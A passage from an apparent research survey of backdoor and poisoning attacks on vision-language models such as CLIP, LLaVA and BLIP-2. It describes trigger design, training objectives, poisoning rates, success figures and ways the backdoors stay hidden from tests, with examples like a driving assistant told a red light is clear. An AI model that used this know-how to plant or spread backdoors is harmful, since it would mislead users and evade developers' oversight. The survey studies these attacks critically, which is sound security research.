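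In the fixed-caption version, the trigger can affect only the picture's embedding, through an unaltered encoder, which is how an adversarial perturbation works. It is therefore unclear how much of the 95% comes from the noise alone. Showing the triggered pictures to ordinary CLIP with handwritten captions would settle this, but Bai and colleagues report ordinary CLIP's clean accuracy and not how often it picks the target class when the trigger is present. The failure on other classes suggests that the noise doesn't account for the whole effect, although the missing control would be better evidence.

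The paper also tested BadEncoder on CLIP for comparison, using the ten-object task with "truck" as the target. The paper's own attack reached 98.57% with 16 labelled pictures per class, 160 in total.

| BadEncoder's extra pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 50,000 from the same dataset as the task | 99.96% |
| 5,000 from the same dataset | 92.47% |
| 1,000 from the same dataset | 17.39% |
| 5,000 of house numbers | 11.45% |

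Bai and colleagues conclude that BadEncoder depends on having many pictures similar to those in the victim's task. The need for many pictures is clear from the table, but the need for similar ones is less certain, because food photos worked well in Jia and colleagues' own tests. Cropped house numbers are much less varied than food photos, so variety may matter more than similarity.

BadCLIP needs less data, but it requires more access than BadEncoder. BadEncoder still works when the victim writes captions or trains a classifier without the attacker's help. In BadCLIP, the victim has to use the attacker's prompt-generating network, and going back to a fixed prompt such as "a photo of a dog" removes the altered part. BadCLIP assumes that a customer pays a dishonest company to adapt CLIP. *SABRE-FL* (2025) applies the idea to federated prompt learning, in which many participants train a shared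 prompt without pooling their data.

### BadVision: making a text-generating VLM see another picture

Text-generating VLMs are harder to attack. CLIP classifies a picture by reducing it to one short embedding, so the attacker only has to move that embedding closer to the target caption's. A model such as LLaVA-1.5 takes as input the embeddings of all 576 patches, nearly 590,000 numbers in total. The attacker has to control much more of the encoder's output to make the model convincingly describe a different picture.

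Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, fine-tune a vision encoder to carry a backdoor, in an attack they call BadVision. The attacker chooses a whole picture as the target, such as a cat on a rug, and trains the encoder to give any photo with the trigger nearly the same output as the original encoder gives the target. The projector and the language model then work as usual, but on the wrong picture.

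Because of this, the answers can go beyond a sentence the attacker wrote in advance. In one example, a driver's assistant based on LLaVA is given a picture of cars stopped at a red light and answers that the driver must slow down. When the trigger is added to the picture, it describes a clear, tree-lined road and answers that it is safe to keep going. It stays consistent when asked whether the driver can turn left.

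Liu and Zhang first keep the encoder fixed and search for faint noise, limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, that moves any picture's output towards the cat's. They then fix this noise as the trigger and fine-tune the encoder with the attack and preservation terms, plus a term meant to make the backdoor harder to detect. In a test on CLIP with only the two basic terms, optimising the trigger first raised the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target from 0.66 to 0.81.

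The attack altered two encoders, the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 and the larger EVA encoder used in MiniGPT-4. Altering each one took 5,000 ordinary photos. It counted as successful on a triggered photo if the VLM's caption mentioned the main content of the target picture. Over 10,000 photos from five datasets, the success rate was 100% for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. In a separate test on 2,000 clean photos, LLaVA never described the target.

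Liu and Zhang optimised the trigger against the original encoder, so the noise might have some effect even without a backdoor. They provide a close comparison, using noise of the same strength designed to have the same effect on unaltered encoders. This noise succeeded on 10% to 53% of pictures with LLaVA, depending on the dataset, and on at most 3% with MiniGPT-4. The noise alone therefore fooled LLaVA about a quarter of the time, and the rest of the attack's success came from fine-tuning the encoder.

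The next table gives LLaVA's scores with the original and the altered encoder. The first three benchmarks score captions on a scale that can exceed 100, and the next two are based on the share of correct answers. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in the picture, and the table shows results for its most difficult version.

| Benchmark | Original encoder | Altered, clean pictures | Altered, with trigger |
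|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| POPE | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 |

Liu and Zhang put the average loss on clean pictures at 1.4 points, while the figures in their detailed results average about 1.8. The loss is almost entirely in the captions, which scored about 5% to 7% lower, while answers to questions hardly changed, so neither average is very informative. On questions with the trigger, LLaVA was right 34% to 35% of the time. This overstates how much of the picture it still saw, because more than a third of the questions call for yes or no, and it got 54% of those right, which is close to guessing. On open questions it was right 15% of the time.

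The attack took 8 hours and 27.2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Liu and Zhang do not name the GPU, but if they used only one, that is 8 GPU-hours. They describe these requirements as relatively low, which is true of the memory but not the time. Two attacks they ran for comparison, which fine-tune LLaVA itself, needed 37.8 gigabytes but finished in 1.5 and 5 hours. A simpler version of BadVision, which makes the VLM fail on pictures with the trigger but not in any particular way, took 2 hours. It cut LLaVA's score on VQAv2 from 78.5 to 0.5 when the trigger was present.

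Liu and Zhang also tried BadEncoder's method on the same two encoders. It succeeded on at least 99% of pictures with EVA but only about 2% with CLIP, where it also ruined LLaVA's captions of clean photos. They suggest that CLIP, the smaller encoder, could not learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. The result is weak evidence about what CLIP can learn, because Jia and colleagues avoided this problem with CLIP when they needed to control only the short embedding, and a collapse on clean pictures can also result from poorly chosen training settings.

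### How far the inheritance extends

The advantage of attacking the encoder is that many models may share it. Liu and Zhang used the altered encoder in the larger LLaVA, whose language model has 13 billion weights instead of 7 billion. The backdoor worked without further training, again with a success rate of 100% and no false activations. The attacks on LLaVA itself had to be redone for the larger model.

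This is a fairly easy case of inheritance because both sizes of LLaVA were designed for the same OpenAI encoder. Liu and Zhang apparently put the altered encoder into finished models, since they describe no retraining of the projector or the language model. A developer who trained a new VLM on the altered encoder would probably inherit the backdoor too, though this is a prediction. For clean pictures, the altered CLIP encoder's output had an average similarity of 0.95 to the original's, so a new projector would learn from nearly the same inputs and treat the cat's embeddings as a cat.

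Developers who also train the encoder, as Qwen2.5-VL's developers did, would change the weights that hold the backdoor. Liu and Zhang report that most of the backdoor's effect survived a short round of fine-tuning on clean pictures, but a new VLM usually gets much more training than that.

The faint trigger is a practical weakness because websites and messaging services often resize or compress pictures. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that this may destroy the noise before the picture reaches the model. A white square would survive more easily, but people could see it.

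### Liang's BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

The attacker does not need a special training objective if the poisoned data are good enough. Bai and colleagues cite a baseline that fine-tunes CLIP on poisoned image-caption pairs in the ordinary way. It had a success rate of 94.60% with a ResNet-50 encoder.

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach further. It is unrelated to Bai's attack of the same name. It assumes an attacker who knows CLIP's structure and weights, has access to its pre-training data or similar data, and controls the training. The attacker designs a visible trigger and a set of target captions, adds them to a small fraction of the image-text pairs, and fine-tunes both of CLIP's networks with the usual contrastive objective. According to Liu and Zhang, this took 500,000 images, a hundred times as many as BadVision used. The main result is that, when defences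 were applied, the attack's success rate was 45.3 points higher than that of earlier attacks.

Because the training is standard, an attacker could in principle release the same poisoned dataset for others to train on. The attacker would then give up control of the training, but would still need a copy of a CLIP model to design the trigger.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to five types of image-text model and eleven datasets. It assumes an attacker with full control over the data, the training or both. The trigger is a small pattern resembling a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. With 0.3% of the training pairs poisoned, the paper reports a success rate of 99.99% when the pattern is added to the image file. In physical attacks, where a camera has to capture the trigger, the rate was 65.03%. This difference matters when reading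 the other success rates above, nearly all of which come from triggers inserted with pixel-level precision.

Both of these attacks were designed to withstand attempts to find the backdoor or clean it out of the encoder.

### Getting someone to use the altered encoder

These experiments are good evidence that somebody with full control over a finished encoder can give it a reliable backdoor with little loss of normal performance. They don't show that anyone would adopt that encoder. Jia and colleagues note that their attack applies only when a developer takes an encoder from an untrusted source, and none of the papers measured how often that happens.

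An attacker from outside the original company would have to compete with the official version, which is free and easy to find. BadEncoder and BadVision aim only to preserve the original's performance on clean pictures, but some scores rose. With Jia and colleagues' small encoder, accuracy on house numbers went from 58.5% to about 69%, and MiniGPT-4's accuracy on GQA went from 31.7% to 37.2%, although its captions got worse. The altered versions of CLIP showed no such gains, so developers would have little reason to prefer them. Bai's attack offers users a real improvement, since its prompts were about ten points more accurate than handwritten captions on the classes used in training. An attacker could also, as Liu and Zhang suggest, hide the altered encoder inside a complete VLM and publish that. Users who choose the VLM for its other qualities may never check where its encoder came from.

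The problem is much smaller for an attacker inside the company that makes the encoder, or one who can replace the official file. Jia and colleagues include a dishonest provider among their possible attackers. Such an attacker's encoder would reach developers through a source they already trust, and a single developer's choice could pass it on to many users. For example, everyone who runs LLaVA-1.5 also runs the encoder that its developers chose.

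## Fine-tuning a text-generating model when the attacker runs the training

BadVision makes a VLM describe the wrong picture. In four other attacks, the model still describes the real picture but adds a phrase, swaps one word for another or points to the wrong object. In each case the attacker fine-tunes a finished VLM, chooses the training objective and releases the result.

### Why free text is harder than a label

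A backdoored VLM has to produce the target phrase while keeping the rest of its answer fluent and true to the picture, whereas a backdoored classifier only has to pick the wrong label. The VLM's goals conflict because it generates each token partly from the tokens before it. If the attacker trains it on captions such as "a brown dog banana runs across the grass", it learns to write "banana", but it also learns that an unrelated word can interrupt a sentence anywhere, and it has to continue the caption with that word in its context. With few training examples, it may start repeating the target phrase or describe the picture less accurately.

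An attack's success rate doesn't measure damage to the rest of the caption. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on BLIP-2, an open VLM, using photos from the Flickr8k collection. The researchers deleted the target phrase from each caption and scored the rest with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. The original model scored 113.5. An older attack that blends a pattern into the whole picture succeeded 100% of the time, but its captions scored only 4.5. TrojVLM's own attack succeeded slightly less often, 97.9% of the time, and its captions scored 114.3.

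### TrojVLM: a fixed phrase and a loss for meaning

In BLIP-2, a component called the Q-Former serves as the projector, condensing the picture into 32 vectors for the language model. TrojVLM trains only the Q-Former and freezes the encoder and the language model. The trigger is a 20-by-20-pixel patch, and the target is a word, a sentence or a web address. In 10% of the training examples, Lyu and colleagues added the patch to the picture and inserted the target at a random place in the caption or answer. A later overview by Lyu counts TrojVLM among the attacks that work without the original training data, but the TrojVLM paper assumes that the attacker has all of that data.

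The training objective adds two losses, each averaged over all the tokens in the text:

word loss = −log(probability of the correct next token)

meaning loss = −(cosine similarity between the predicted and the correct token's embedding)

If the correct word is "dog", the word loss depends only on the probability of "dog", regardless of whether the remaining probability goes to "puppy" or "spoon". The meaning loss is lower when it goes to "puppy", because the embedding of "puppy" is closer to that of "dog". Penalizing near misses less than nonsensical words should keep the text on its subject. For triggered pictures, the correct text includes the target phrase, so the meaning loss also rewards the model for writing the phrase.

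The attack would work without the meaning loss, which is a refinement. Lyu and colleagues repeated the attack without it and show examples of what can go wrong, such as the phrase "eating a spoon", but the average effect was small. On triggered Flickr8k pictures, the captions lost between 2.3 and 5.9 CIDEr points, depending on the target, and still scored between 108 and 113, close to the original model's 113.5. Scores for answering questions fell by less than two points, and success rates by at most 1.5.

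The structure of the Q-Former may help explain why the description survives. In one example, a visualisation showed one of the 32 vectors responding to an area that included the patch, while others responded to the plates in the photo. Lyu and colleagues also blanked out 99% of a picture's embeddings, keeping only those that contained the patch. The model wrote the target sentence, followed by a stock description of a man in a white shirt. With everything blank, it wrote only the stock description. Apparently the patch alone can trigger the target sentence, which leaves the other vectors free to carry the picture's content.

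### VLOOD: working without the original data

An outsider who downloads a VLM usually doesn't have its training data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore designed VLOOD for an attacker with only the model and some public pictures, and described it in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*. VLOOD uses 3,000 clean image-text pairs and a triggered copy of each, and again trains only the Q-Former. They fine-tuned BLIP-2 on one dataset, planted the backdoor with pairs from another, and tested the result on the first. For captioning, the datasets were COCO and Flickr, which both consist of everyday photos with short descriptions written by people, so this is a fairly mild test of whether the attack works with unfamiliar data.

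When trained with the word loss alone, the model produced the target phrase for 99.9% of triggered pictures but also for 62.7% of clean ones. VLOOD adds two loss terms and a changing weight to prevent the model from producing the phrase for clean pictures.

The clean-knowledge term does the job of the preservation term in the attacks on CLIP, but it compares predictions for the next token instead of embeddings:

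difference = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. The difference is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original assigns 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat", and the altered model assigns 60% and 40%, the difference is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23.

The concept-consistency term applies to triggered pictures and serves the same purpose as TrojVLM's meaning loss. It adds up the absolute differences between the embeddings of the predicted and correct tokens, averages these sums over the text, and passes the result S through the curve 1 / (1 + e^−S) to keep it below 1. The curve is almost flat once S exceeds about 10, which a sum over thousands of numbers may easily do. The term would then have almost no influence on training unless the attacker scales the distances down.

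The weight λ sets the balance between clean and triggered examples:

total loss = (1 − λ) × (word loss on clean examples + clean-knowledge term) + λ × (word loss on triggered examples + concept-consistency term)

After each pass through the data, the method subtracts the model's performance on triggered examples from its performance on clean ones and adds the difference to λ. This raises λ when the model does better on clean examples, which makes training concentrate on the backdoor, and lowers it when the model does better on triggered ones.

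Lyu and colleagues tested these parts separately on Flickr8k. The last two columns give CIDEr scores.

| Training objective | Phrase on clean pictures | Phrase on triggered pictures | Clean captions | Triggered captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word loss only | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| With clean-knowledge term | 0% | 0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| With concept-consistency term | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
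| With both terms, no changing weight | 0% | 0% | 114.1 | 111.6 |
| With changing weight only | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| Complete VLOOD | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

The clean-knowledge term is strong enough to erase the backdoor, and the changing weight restores it. The evidence for including the concept-consistency term is weaker. The term should improve the captions of triggered pictures, but those captions scored no higher with the complete method than with the word loss alone.

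Another test casts some doubt on the whole table. It replaced both added terms with second copies of the word loss, which apparently gives the same objective as "changing weight only" with every loss counted twice. Yet the phrase appeared on 98.5% of clean pictures instead of none. The outcome may depend heavily on details of the training run, and the table gives only one figure per setting, which is not enough to rule that out.

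On captions, the complete VLOOD method had success rates of at least 99.7% on three datasets, and its clean scores were within about two points of the original model's. GPT-4 judged 90% of a sample of its clean captions to be similar in meaning to the original model's, compared with 43% for an ordinary patch attack trained on as little data. Scores fell more on question answering, from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. TrojVLM, which used the original data, lost at most 1.6 points on either. As in *BackdoorVLM*, the fine-tuning itself may account for part of VLOOD's drop.

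### BadToken: changing one word

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) proposed a backdoor whose trigger makes the model replace one chosen word with another, which is harder to spot than an inserted advertisement. In their driving example, "red" becomes "green" in a description of a traffic light. If the description wouldn't have contained "red", the model should answer normally even with the trigger present. A second version of the attack adds a fixed text, such as a web address or invented medical advice.

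To teach the model this condition, they used 1,000 pictures whose descriptions contain the source word and 1,000 random ones. The unaltered model generated the training descriptions, so the altered model learned to change a word without picking up a different style. The version that adds text used 2,000 random pictures. Both versions use LoRA to train every part of the VLM, including the vision encoder. The objective combines a loss for triggered pictures, a loss for clean pictures, and a preservation term like BadEncoder's, which is applied to the output of the encoder and projector.

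Yuan and colleagues also tested an attack on LLaVA-1.5 that changes "dog" to "cat", removing each part of its objective in turn. Without the loss for clean pictures, the model wrote "cat" for 90% of clean dog photos. Without the term that preserves the embeddings, the success rate stayed at 97%, but ROUGE-L, a caption score based on shared word order, fell from 31.6 to 25.0. Removing that term made little difference to the version of the attack that adds text.

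For LLaVA-1.5, success rates over five word pairs averaged 97.4% in captions and 65.2% in answers to questions. Over five added texts, they averaged 99.6% and 28.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low rates on questions to the short answers, which leave little room for an added sentence. The training data may matter just as much, because they planted the backdoor with requests for detailed descriptions and then tested it on questions. TrojVLM and VLOOD trained on questions for their question-answering tests and had success rates above 97%.

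Each main test used 100 pictures. A repeat with 1,000 pictures confirmed the high success rates on captions, at 99.8% for changing "dog" to "cat" and 99.9% for adding a web address. The evidence that the rest of the answer stays the same is weaker. In one published example, the original model described sliced carrots, but two of the five models trained to add text described an orange. With MiniGPT-4, the average ROUGE-L score on clean captions rose from 13.8 to 30.8 in the word-swapping attack. Such a large change means the model was writing very different captions, although the paper counts it as preserved performance.

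In BadToken, freezing the vision encoder cut the success rate from 98% to 26% for swapping a word and from 100% to 48% for adding text. TrojVLM shows that freezing the encoder doesn't always prevent a backdoor. BadToken makes only three passes through 2,000 pictures, so the unfrozen parts of the model may have needed more training to learn the trigger. Using 500 pictures instead of 2,000 also reduced the success rate, to 45% for swapping a word.

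### IAG: locating the wrong object

Some VLMs can answer "Where is the birthday cake?" with the coordinates of a box around the cake. Software agents rely on this ability to find buttons on a screen. *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor that makes the model locate a different object, which the attacker can choose for each picture.

A fixed patch can't specify an arbitrary object, so IAG uses a second network to make the triggers. This network takes a picture and a description of the attacker's object, such as "wine", and produces faint noise to add to the picture. The attacker trains both models together, so the network learns to encode the description in the noise and the VLM learns to follow it instead of the user's question.

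Li and colleagues altered 5% of the training examples. For RefCOCO, a dataset of objects with descriptions, that is roughly 850 of 17,000 pictures. They used LoRA and also trained the projector or vision module, for about 2,000 steps of 128 examples each. At the speed they report, this would take about 11 hours for LLaVA-1.5.

An attack succeeded if the predicted box and the box around the attacker's object overlapped on more than half of the total area they covered. On RefCOCO, the success rate was 66.9% for InternVL-2.5, 58.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and 48.9% for Ferret. Li and colleagues attribute these moderate rates to the many objects and descriptions that the model had never seen in training. Ordinary mistakes also limit the rate, since even the clean InternVL-2.5 found only 90.3% of the objects that users asked for directly. When Li and colleagues adapted the attack to make LLaVA-1.5 answer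 questions with one of 1,000 hateful sentences, all of which had appeared in training, the success rate was 95%.

Their experiments include the control missing from Bai's BadCLIP. They trained the noise network against unaltered VLMs, which makes the noise an adversarial perturbation. This noise succeeded on only about 4% of RefCOCO pictures and about 17% of those in Flickr30k Entities, where the backdoor succeeded on 40% to 46%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the altered weights.

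InternVL-2.5's accuracy on clean RefCOCO images fell by less than a point. According to the supplement to *IAG*, its scores fell further on general tests, from 65.0 to 62.1 on RealWorldQA and from 82.7 to 78.4 on MMBench. As with VLOOD, some of this loss may be the normal effect of fine-tuning on a narrow task.

### Which of these results can be compared

In the table, TrojVLM's results are for the sentence target, and BadToken's are averages over five targets. The caption results for TrojVLM and VLOOD come from Flickr8k, and their question-answering results come from OK-VQA. IAG's results come from RefCOCO.

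| Attack and task | Model | Part trained | Training examples | Success rate | Clean score, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM, captions | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 10% of the dataset altered | 97.9% | CIDEr 113.5 → 114.7 |
| TrojVLM, questions | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 10% of the dataset altered | 98.1% | VQA score 45.0 → 43.4 |
| VLOOD, captions | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 3,000 clean, 3,000 triggered | 99.9% | CIDEr 113.5 → 115.0 |
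| VLOOD, questions | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 3,000 clean, 3,000 triggered | 97.7% | VQA score 45.0 → 39.4 |
| BadToken, swapped word, captions | LLaVA-1.5 | All parts, by LoRA | 2,000 pictures | 97.4% | ROUGE-L 30.95 → 30.15 |
| BadToken, swapped word, questions | LLaVA-1.5 | All parts, by LoRA | 2,000 pictures | 65.2% | ROUGE-L 61.73 → 60.78 |
| BadToken, added text, captions | LLaVA-1.5 | All parts, by LoRA | 2,000 pictures | 99.6% | ROUGE-L 29.27 → 29.20 |
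| BadToken, added text, questions | LLaVA-1.5 | All parts, by LoRA | 2,000 pictures | 28.2% | ROUGE-L 59.73 → 58.00 |
| IAG, locating objects | LLaVA-1.5 | LoRA, plus projector or vision module | 5% of about 17,000 pictures altered | 58.9% | Accuracy 82.1% → 80.7% |
| IAG, locating objects | InternVL-2.5 | LoRA, plus projector or vision module | 5% of about 17,000 pictures altered | 66.9% | Accuracy 90.3% → 89.5% |

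Only the TrojVLM and VLOOD rows can be compared fairly directly, because they use the same model and test sets, and both count an attack as successful if the exact phrase appears anywhere in the answer. Their training data differ, which was the purpose of VLOOD.

BadToken tests word swapping only on pictures that contain the source object, and its clean scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's descriptions instead of human captions. Its ROUGE-L scores therefore don't show whether LLaVA-1.5 writes better captions than BLIP-2. IAG's success rate measures the position of a box. Its 67% rate doesn't make it a weaker attack than TrojVLM, at 98%, because locating any object the attacker names is harder than repeating one sentence.

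Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how much the task matters. They adapted TrojVLM and VLOOD to locating objects by giving each target in the training data its own patch. At test time, they used the patch whose target was closest in meaning to the object they wanted. With InternVL-2.5 on RefCOCO, TrojVLM succeeded in 45.2% of cases and VLOOD in 47.8%, about half their usual rates.

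### Does a backdoor matter if the attacker controls everything?

An attacker with full control of the training could publish any harmful model without a backdoor. In one of the two scenarios that Yuan and colleagues describe, the attacker runs the model and sells access to it. A backdoor adds very little there, because the attacker can change "red" to "green" in the answers with a few lines of ordinary code.

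In their other scenario, which Li and colleagues also assume, users download the model and run it themselves. The attacker then has no access to the model's answers, so any harmful behaviour has to be in the weights. An openly harmful model would fail the first test, but a backdoored one can pass because users don't know which trigger to test for. The caption scores support this, since no clean CIDEr score for TrojVLM or VLOOD on BLIP-2 fell by more than about two points.

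Other tests might reveal the alteration. A copy presented as the original should match the original's published results, so a five-point loss on VQAv2, as with VLOOD, would stand out. The same loss would be less noticeable in a model offered as a new fine-tuned version, which has no earlier results to match. The VLOOD model also produced its target phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection", in 2.1% of its answers to ordinary OK-VQA questions. If such errors are independent, somebody who asks 100 of these questions has an 88% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. *Phantasia* (2026), which re-tested TrojVLM and VLOOD against adapted defences, concludes that researchers have significantly overestimated how well current attacks stay hidden.

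Even an undetected backdoor does nothing until the trigger reaches the model. Yuan and colleagues chose logos and watermarks as triggers because they are easy to place in real pictures. Web pages suit the attacker better. In Li and colleagues' example, a software agent looks at a page the attacker has prepared, and the backdoor directs it to an advertisement or a malicious link. On a dataset of web interfaces, this worked in 26% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker whose page receives many visits could still profit at that rate, though it would be a poor rate against one chosen victim.

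## Fine-tuning data poisoned by an outsider

An attacker who trains a backdoored model still has to get people to use it. Supplying only the data avoids that problem, because the victim trains the model and releases it under a name that users may already trust, but the attacker gives up control of the training.

Outsiders can poison fine-tuning data because developers often use examples that other people made. Good examples are expensive to produce, since each one for a text-generating VLM needs a picture, an instruction and a written answer. Zhong and colleagues describe a company that combines datasets from public collections such as Hugging Face, where a single malicious contributor could plant a backdoor. Developers may also collect captioned pictures from the web or pay crowdworkers to write examples.

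Attackers can also plant backdoors through fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads examples and the model's owner runs a standard training job on them. The customer may be the victim, if the examples came from a poisoned public dataset, or the attacker, who then builds an app on the adapted model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Ads*, give Google's Vertex AI as an example of a service that trains a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed before the user's input, while the model's weights stay fixed. They trained such prompts on their own machines, and the prompts added an advertisement to 92% to 94% of the answers about food where the attacker wanted one. The test doesn't cover any checks a real service might run on uploads before training. An attacker who runs the app has little need for a backdoor, so poisoned uploads matter more when the customer is the victim.

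### VL-Trojan: a trigger for a frozen encoder

Fine-tuning usually leaves the vision encoder frozen, which makes an image trigger hard to learn. The frozen encoder gives a photo nearly the same embedding with or without a small patch, but the poisoned data trains the rest of the model to output "banana" when the patch is present and a normal description when it is absent.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, got around this by using a copy of the encoder to design the patch. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM that uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder. Its fine-tuning changes only the modules between the encoder and the language model. They searched for a patch that moves the photos' embeddings far from their original positions and close together. The trainable modules can then learn to connect this distinct group of embeddings with the target. The attack also adds a short string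 of characters to the instruction, chosen to change its embedding as much as possible.

They put both triggers into 116 examples and changed the answers to mention a banana. That was 0.5% of the about 23,200 examples in a dataset of image descriptions, and 0.16% of the about 72,500 in a dataset about the differences between two pictures. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model mentioned a banana in captions of triggered COCO photos.

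| Trigger | Trained on descriptions | Trained on differences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 37.3% | 26.8% |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 30.7% | 37.2% |
| VL-Trojan | 99.8% | 99.98% |

The captions of clean photos scored 87.2 on CIDEr whether or not the fine-tuning data included the poisoned descriptions.

With 58 poisoned descriptions, the plain patch succeeded 0.7% of the time and the designed patch 96.7%. A patch designed only to move the embeddings of triggered photos away from those of clean photos succeeded 89.0% of the time, and one designed only to bring the triggered embeddings closer together succeeded 16.6% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from making triggered photos different from clean ones. With 23 examples, the full attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

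These results assume the attacker has the victim's encoder. A public encoder is easy to get, but a true outsider wouldn't know which encoder the victim uses. When Liang and colleagues designed the patch with three other CLIP encoders instead, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time with two of them and 64.6% of the time with the third. Adding the text trigger raised the success rate above 97% for all three.

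The patch had almost no effect with two of the substitutes, so the text trigger probably accounts for nearly all of the success there. Testing the text trigger alone with the same 116 examples would have shown whether it does. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder may therefore need to control the user's question as well as the picture.

### Shadowcast: poisoning without a trigger

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also relies on data alone, but it has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The poisoned model gives the wrong answer for ordinary photos of a chosen subject. In one test, it identified new photos of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attack is broader than targeted poisoning, which affects only one picture.

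To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes a photo of Biden and writes a caption that mentions him. The attacker then changes the pixel values, each by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, until the encoder gives the photo nearly the same embedding as a photo of Trump. A person checking the data sees Biden with a matching caption, but the language model receives an embedding that resembles Trump's and learns to connect it with the caption about Biden. A frozen encoder helps this attack because the altered photo's embedding stays the same throughout training.

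Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus the poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples (0.9%), the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50 (1.4%), it succeeded on over 95% of the Trump photos and over 80% of the pictures in a second task, where the model mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. Preparing each poisoned picture took 86 seconds on one A4000 processor, so 50 would take about 72 minutes.

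Of two other tasks, one made the model describe junk food as healthy, and the other made it describe video games as good for physical health. The unpoisoned model already described video games that way for about half of the test pictures, so only the increase above that share counts as an effect of the attack.

Shadowcast also needs an encoder to design the pictures. Designing them with a different VLM weakened the attack but usually didn't stop it. Compressing the training pictures as JPEGs left it effective in three of the four tasks.

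An attack without a trigger doesn't require access to the user's input. But it is easier to notice, since anyone who shows the model a photo of Trump may see the error.

### When users' pictures differ from the attacker's

An outsider may not know what kind of pictures the model will receive. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang et al., 2024) tested whether triggers still work when the training pictures look different from the users'. This follow-up to VL-Trojan, by several of the same researchers, used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or realist style. The researchers poisoned 5% of them, fine-tuned OpenFlamingo and tested it on ordinary photos. If they used all 23,200 descriptions, 5% is about 1,160 examples.

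| Trigger | Success after expressionist training | Success after realist training |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Patch optimised for the victim model | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| Change to the picture's low frequencies | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Pattern generated for each picture | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| Plain patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8% | 0.9% |

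Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger carries over better if it doesn't depend on a particular model or type of picture. Triggers that alter the picture according to its content, such as warping, mostly failed. The plain patch also failed, even though it is always the same. A visualisation showed that the patch attracted some of the model's attention, but the rest of the picture had more influence on the answer. A trigger therefore also has to be conspicuous enough to outweigh the picture's normal content.

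Their experiments with text support this. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% (about 116 examples), a trigger of six ordinary characters succeeded 4.8% of the time, and a twelve-character trigger succeeded 54.4% of the time. Six characters that included unusual symbols succeeded over 99% of the time. Such symbols are rare in the training data, so the model has few other associations with them. These results also make it more likely that the text trigger accounted for most of VL-Trojan's success when it used the wrong encoder.

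The researchers then designed a trigger with these properties, a half-transparent yellow oval placed over the parts of the picture that most affect the answer. They measured the fraction of an attack's usual success rate that remains after the change of style, with a maximum of 1. (The paper's printed formula reverses the subtraction, but the scores fit this definition.) On OpenFlamingo, the oval scored about 0.8 and the plain patch less than 0.2. But on BLIP-2, the oval scored only 0.21 and 0.26 for the two styles. The blended pattern scored at least 0.98 on every model, so the oval's advantage over it is covering less of the picture.

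The study's best-known result is a 97% success rate with 0.2% of the dataset poisoned, or 700 of 350,000 examples. The abstract attributes this result to the new trigger, but the body of the paper reports success rates of up to 97% for all the attacks in the comparison, including the plain patch, so the result is weak evidence for the new design.

It also provides little evidence about a complete change of style, because the 350,000 examples included ordinary web photos. In an earlier experiment, the plain patch worked well as long as at least 10% of the training data came from the original, unaltered set. So an outsider whose examples end up in a large mixed dataset may not need a special trigger.

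### Triggers that users supply themselves

Three newer designs use the meaning of the input as the trigger instead of a patch, so an unsuspecting user can activate the backdoor.

The attack by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to one by a true outsider, because it needs neither the victim's encoder nor any knowledge of the training run. To create a mismatch between picture and question, they take a question about a blue bus, replace "blue" with another colour, such as "red", and use a VLM to check whether the picture contains a bus of that colour. They keep the altered question if it doesn't. They can also leave the question alone and recolour or replace the object in the picture. The dataset also includes matching pairs, so that the word "red" alone doesn't activate the backdoor.

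The average success rate across four VLMs was over 98%. The attack also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, which would be 200 examples in a dataset of 20,000. A model trained on edited pictures responded to altered questions about unedited pictures over 98.7% of the time. Traces left by the image editor can't explain this result, so it is good evidence that the model had learned to recognise the mismatch.

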